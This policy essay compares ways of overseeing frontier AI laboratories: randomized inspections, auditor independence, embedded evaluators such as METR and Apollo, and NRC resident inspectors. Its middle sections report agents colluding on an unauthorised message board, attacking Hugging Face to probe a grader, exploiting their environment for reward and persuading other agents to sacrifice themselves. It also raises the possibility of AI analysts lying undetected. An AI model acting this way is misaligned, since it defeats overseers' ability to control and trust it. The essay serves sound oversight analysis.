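The EU's powers over AI models are too new to have a record, so experiments in other industries are a better guide to what inspections achieve. California's workplace safety agency has randomly chosen some businesses in dangerous industries for inspection, which allows a fair comparison with similar businesses it didn't choose. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 matched ones. Injury rates at the inspected workplaces fell by 9.4% relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. There was no detectable harm to jobs or sales.

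This is good evidence that inspections can improve safety, at least when inspectors can penalise what they find. But it comes from one state and from industries with many visible hazards, such as unguarded machines. An inspector walking around an AI laboratory mostly sees desks. A comparable hazard there might be a test environment carelessly connected to the internet, which an expert with the right access could find from anywhere. The threat of inspection could still make companies check their own settings, but the benefit would come more from inspectors' access and penalties than from visiting in person.

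It would also be harder to tell whether AI inspections worked. The California researchers could count injuries from compensation claims, but AI laboratories have no comparable count of harms. An inspection that made staff better at spotting incidents could make a laboratory look worse by raising the number it recorded.

More inspections don't always improve compliance much. In the industrial Indian state of Gujarat, Esther Duflo and colleagues worked with the environmental regulator to double the rate of inspections at a random group of factories. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) reports that compliance rose only slightly. The researchers attributed this to poor targeting, because the extra random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits the regulator chose itself. An inspector of AI laboratories who follows up a suspicious incident may therefore achieve more than one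 who visits every laboratory on a fixed schedule.

An earlier experiment in Gujarat is more relevant to the new audit laws. Factories there had to choose and pay their own private auditors to measure their pollution. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo and colleagues had auditors assigned at random to about half of 473 factories and paid a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more for accuracy.

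Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulate matter, when the true figure was 59%. A regulator who trusted a clean report would therefore have been wrong more than half the time. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant, and the factories they audited later cut their pollution.

The experiment changed several things together, so it can't show whether random assignment, central payment, repeat measurements or paying auditors for accuracy accounted for most of the effect. But the conflict of interest it addressed isn't limited to pollution audits. If a state lets AI developers choose and pay their auditors, it will start with the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. The EU avoids part of the problem by having the Commission appoint the experts.

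Repeat checks could be easier for AI than for factories, because a second team can rerun a sample of tests on a saved copy of the same model. It's harder to repeat an audit of how staff behaved, though a second auditor could reread some of the same logs. Random assignment may work less well for AI, because Gujarat had hundreds of factories and plenty of auditors, while there are only a few frontier developers and not many firms that could audit them. Choosing randomly among three firms that all want consulting work from the same developers wouldn't make them very independent.

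Surprise seems to matter less in inspections than one might expect. *Unannounced versus announced hospital surveys* (2017), a randomised trial in Denmark by Lars Ehlers and colleagues, compared 12 hospitals that received unannounced surveys with 11 that received announced ones. It found no significant difference in compliance with 113 indicators, although the researchers had expected the unannounced surveys to find more failings.

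The trial covered only 23 hospitals and may have been too small to detect a modest effect. The hospitals were also used to accreditation and knew the standards, so they may have stayed ready for inspection all the time. The surveyors may also have missed the same failings in both groups. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that an unannounced visit to a laboratory would reveal much more than an announced one.

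Before an inspection, an AI company could also delete a damaging message in seconds or tune a model to pass a test it knew was coming. Hospital staff can tidy a ward, but they would struggle to change every patient's treatment overnight. An AI inspector would therefore gain more from keeping the test questions and the choice of logs secret than from arriving unannounced. The Commission's power to switch off a developer's logging would help keep the questions secret. To protect the logs, officials would need to order the company to preserve them before it knew which ones they wanted. Article 75a allows such an order for AI systems.

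## Independent evaluators working inside the laboratories

An embedded evaluator can spend months inside a laboratory, read internal records and come back to a question the next day, which nobody on a guided visit can do. Anthropic and OpenAI promised this kind of access in September 2026. But so far the companies have chosen the evaluators and negotiated what they may see and publish.

### The September proposal

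In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He proposed three steps, which were embedded evaluators, common standards and limits among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He considered the evaluators, the first step, key to verifying any such commitments.

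The evaluators would come from outside organisations such as METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. They would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its finished models and how it trains them. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), they would have a desk, an access badge, a company computer and permissions similar to the company's own risk teams. They could talk directly to employees and publish without Anthropic's editorial control. Anthropic could remove sensitive information, but not findings that were only unfavourable.

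Part of Amodei's case for independent evaluators is that, although Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages on its models and their risks, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026) highlights this admission.

Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The comparison works better for access than for reporting. A bank supervisor reports to an authority that can give the bank orders, whereas his evaluators would rely mainly on publishing their findings. Legislators would read the same report as everyone else, with the company's redactions.

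Sam Altman said that giving evaluators employee-like access was a good idea and that OpenAI would do it too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

### What Anthropic had done by December

The companies first negotiated over publication. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cited people familiar with the talks as saying that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, three weeks after the promises. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. The companies also feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. One proposed safeguard was for employees to watch the evaluators work, which would have made frank conversations with staff unlikely.

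On 15 October Anthropic announced much better terms. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers.

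Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic set these categories in advance and encourages employees to share information with the team as they would with a colleague working on the same risks. Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*, METR accepts no funding from Anthropic or any other AI company and relies on donations and public money.

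This access is close to what Amodei promised, but only METR has it. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier conduct narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in that tier and is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, was the first embedded evaluator that Anthropic named. Anthropic pays Faculty directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the laboratories they assess. Clubic lists financial independence among Anthropic's own criteria, and Faculty doesn't seem to meet it.

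In November, Anthropic's chief executive confirmed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that work with embedded evaluators had begun, and he included them among five elements that AI safety legislation should contain. METR's team doesn't seem to have published an assessment from inside Anthropic by December, so outsiders can't yet judge how Anthropic uses its right to redact.

### What OpenAI had done by December

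While OpenAI was still negotiating with evaluators, it fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Even if OpenAI had good grounds, the dismissals could easily make its staff more cautious about answering evaluators' questions.

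On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations:

- Apollo Research has a team of six working within OpenAI for four months. It is assessing whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and sets its own priorities within that run. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, awaits agreement on its scope.
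- Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality of OpenAI's safety evaluations. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire, which studies what happens inside a model as it works, is analysing training runs, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

Apollo has much less access than an employee. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reported that OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may speak to and can withhold information for security, intellectual property or technical reasons. Apollo may not publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an employee contradicts the company, Apollo therefore needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent evidence before it can publish the claim. If OpenAI declines to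 confirm a point, Apollo can disclose that.

In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She thought that only two of the four assessors could talk to employees. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no agreed standards yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list.

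The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of partners but concluded that OpenAI hadn't kept Altman's promise, partly because none of the four was checking whether the company follows its own safety practices. This criticism seems right. The closest planned work is a second Transluce assessment in early 2027, on how test results inform decisions to release a model.

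METR had also asked to analyse incidents inside the company, but the agreements don't cover this, which is a large omission. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California sued OpenAI in the week of the announcement, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control".

### The auditor in the White House accord

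OpenAI linked its November agreements to another promise, the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September. It isn't legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The chief executive of Microsoft and the founder of Amazon attended the meeting but didn't sign.

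The accord has four layers: controls on models during training and use, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the outside auditor or evaluator assesses "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". An auditor could do that job properly by confirming that the company's existing safeguards work, without asking whether they cover the right risks.

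The auditor reports to the board committee, and the four commitments don't require anyone to publish anything. They also don't require the auditor to work on site, speak to staff in private or stay for a minimum period. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord creates no common auditor or single testing method. A company could therefore meet the commitments by hiring a consultancy and showing its report to three directors, while legislators learned only that an audit had taken place.

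Still, the accord covers Google, Meta and xAI, which made no promise as specific as Anthropic's. The board committee must also make sure the company fixes any problem the auditor identifies. METR's terms at Anthropic give nobody that duty.

### METR at OpenAI

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, which took place before any of these promises, is the best documented case of extended access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had already given METR non-public information and access to their most capable internal models for a May 2026 report, which documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

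Three people investigated the attack: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI. Their paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), states that they spent six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI first invited them for two days at the end of July, then asked them back for 5 and 6 August to clarify how it had constructed the datasets. It invited them again for 15 and 16 August, when it supplied a fuller set of transcripts because they had criticised the earlier set as incomplete.

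The evaluators could read the agents' logs only in OpenAI's offices, where they stayed until ten each night. OpenAI eventually shared more than 1,000 very long transcripts. The published terms mostly cover records and are less clear about which employees the team could question. However, the three people OpenAI later fired had worked closely on the investigation.

The team found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had accidentally given the agents impossible tasks, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. The agents found a way to cheat, wrongly believed the automated grader would fail them for it, and attacked other systems partly to learn how the grader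 worked. Some agents persuaded others to sacrifice themselves to get information for the group.

Three people could not have read all this, since even at 12 hours a day, each would have had about 11 seconds per message or file in their share. They relied heavily on AI, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to go through the data. Wijk called the AI analysis "very credulous" because the agents' own reasoning often swayed it. The team noticed no lying in the model's analysis, but wrote that "we are not confident we would have detected it if it occurred" (quoted in Mother Jones, *We're now relying on AI to police AI*, 2026).

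OpenAI also limited the investigation to about one week of a two-month episode. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, thought the team had missed arguably the most important part, in which the agents compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure. The investigators reported that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions. That is reassuring about the week they studied, but it doesn't cover the other seven or so weeks.

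### OpenAI's own account

OpenAI published its report on the same day, 26 August. It was 38 pages long to METR's 91 but covered the whole two months, so it is the better source on when the company could have reacted. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the main dates. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was safe. On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible. It conceded that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

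Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes another admission, that agents in one training run increasingly learned to exploit their surroundings when their proper tools failed, and that training rewarded them for it in some cases. OpenAI's report disclosed these damaging facts, so it wasn't a whitewash. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the company also hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its main findings.

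METR's report gives far more detail on how the agents organised themselves and what they seemed to be trying to do. A legislator would need both reports to understand the incident, but neither would let them check OpenAI's account of the weeks METR didn't cover.

### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, argued in The Indian Express that if outsiders can get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, they can also get access to AI. Of the two industries, nuclear has the closer equivalent to embedded evaluators. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed resident inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s, normally at least two at each site.

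Nuclear plant operators can't refuse the NRC's resident inspectors. Federal law lets the NRC inspect plants, and a plant can't run without an NRC licence. Under section 50.70 of the NRC's regulations, the operator must provide rent-free office space and give resident inspectors immediate access equivalent to that of regular plant employees. Staff may not warn one another that an inspector has arrived. Amodei's "employee-like access" is a similar standard, but nuclear operators are legally required to provide such access.

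Resident inspectors are at the plant on most working days. They walk through it, watch operators at work and read maintenance records. They report to managers in an NRC regional office, and the NRC can fine the company that runs the plant or order it to shut a reactor down. The NRC also publishes inspection reports, except those on sensitive matters such as security, so members of Congress can read what the inspectors found and question the NRC about it.

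The NRC also worries about inspectors becoming too familiar with the operators they oversee. It has traditionally moved inspectors to another site after seven years at most, restricts the shares they can own in the industry, and has managers check that inspectors remain objective. Operators pay for much of this work through fees, but they pay the agency and can't choose the inspector.

Resident inspection can still fail badly. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football into the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. Resident inspectors with full legal access had been on site every day while the damage developed, but nobody had examined the lid closely enough to catch it earlier.

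| Arrangement | Basis | Time inside | Access to staff | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August 2026 | Invitation | 6 days | Some contact; terms unclear | OpenAI could redact |
| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Company's commitment | Ongoing | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Anthropic can redact narrow categories |
| Apollo at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Agreement with the company | 4 months | Pre-approved staff; others on request | OpenAI can redact evidence and decline to confirm what staff said |
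| Auditor under the White House accord | Voluntary pledge | Unspecified | Unspecified | No duty to publish |
| NRC resident inspector | Federal law | Most working days, for years | Same access to the plant as employees | NRC decides, under public rules |

### The case for embedding

The strongest evidence for longer visits comes from METR's six-day investigation. Cotra said the team's view of the incident "changed in big ways" over the six days, and that they didn't understand some major points, such as the complex way the agents organised themselves, until the last day. If OpenAI had ended the investigation after two days, the team could have published an honest report that was wrong about important things.

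Outsiders who stay longer are also more likely to witness a serious incident. If, to use invented numbers, a laboratory has one at random about every 30 days and spends three days dealing with it, a legislator who makes a brief visit has roughly a 10% chance of arriving while staff are handling one. Evaluators who stay for four months would expect four incidents and have about a 98% chance of being there for at least one. They could find out who raised the alarm and whether anyone overruled them while people still remembered. But a team with Apollo's terms would have no right to examine any of the incidents, even if it was in the building for all four.

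Embedded evaluators can also study a model while the company is training it, whereas AISI mostly tests versions that companies hand over.

### The case against

The most serious weakness is that these evaluations require the company's consent. A company that chooses its evaluators and sets their scope can also decline to renew them, so an evaluator who wants to return has a reason to stay on good terms. METR and Redwood acknowledged in a footnote to their report that their work depends on "strong working relationships with companies". The report did not flatter OpenAI, and the footnote doesn't show that they softened it, but readers have to trust the evaluators' integrity more than their independence from the company.

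Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to any self-policing by the industry and notes that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is winning the race he wants to slow down. This is a better argument against letting companies set the pace than against independent evaluators, whose findings could embarrass Anthropic as easily as any other company. Karpf would presumably object less if a public authority appointed the evaluators.

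Disputes over confidentiality are hard to avoid, because the same fact about how a company trained its model can be both a trade secret and the best clue to why the model misbehaved. Evaluators can also leak information by accident. METR (2026) disclosed that in March one of its researchers had left a system open to the internet for several days, which let attackers steal an access key for public models. It also found that the attackers could have read some sensitive model output, although it believes they didn't. Laboratories can fairly ask evaluators to meet high security standards, but the need for security doesn't justify keeping unfavourable findings secret.

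Funding is a problem even for the nonprofits. In CNBC's report, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked, "Who is paying for these companies to do their work?" Donations keep METR independent of the laboratories but might not pay for permanent teams in every one. If the laboratories paid evaluators directly, they would recreate the conflict of interest that made pollution audits in Gujarat unreliable. A possible compromise, based on the NRC's fees, is for developers to pay a public body, which would pick the evaluator.

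Evaluators' familiarity with laboratory staff will be harder to manage than inspectors' familiarity with staff at nuclear plants. Sharing an office with engineers for a year could lead to a mild form of regulatory capture. The NRC can protect an inspector's judgement by moving them to another plant, but there are only a few frontier laboratories, and they want to prevent such moves because evaluators could take secrets to competitors. Long breaks between postings might protect both the evaluators' judgement and the laboratories' secrets, but few people are qualified to replace the evaluators during those breaks.

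Even an evaluator with perfect access may not know what to measure. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to learn much from test results about anything beyond the specific settings of the test.

### When legislators would learn more than from a visit

METR's report on six days at OpenAI contains far more information than any published note of a legislators' visit. Whether embedded evaluators keep doing better than visiting legislators depends on conditions that companies can, for now, grant or refuse. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed conditions that would deal with much of the problem: developers would allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

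The scope of the evaluator's work matters at least as much. Legislators writing a law on safety frameworks mostly need to know whether companies follow the frameworks they already have, so an evaluator should be free to pick a recent release and find out who approved it, what the tests had found and what objections were recorded. A four-month study of one training run may be excellent science without answering these questions.

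Employees who speak to evaluators need protection, or private interviews won't reveal much. OpenAI's rule on confirming what staff say would be less harmful if every report had to list how many requests for confirmation the company refused and on what subjects. An evaluator could publish that list without revealing secrets, and a committee could use it to decide what to ask the company at a hearing.

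Evaluators would also need permission to talk to legislators. A confidentiality agreement could stop them from answering a committee's questions about something the company had redacted, even in a closed session. A law could allow them to give the full report to a regulator and brief the relevant committee in confidence. It could also require a company to announce when it dismisses an evaluator or cuts their access, and why, much as a public company must disclose a change of auditor.

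Until such a law exists, committees can get some of this by asking. They could meet privately with METR's team before visiting Anthropic, ask which records the team had requested and not received, and then ask Anthropic for those records during the tour.
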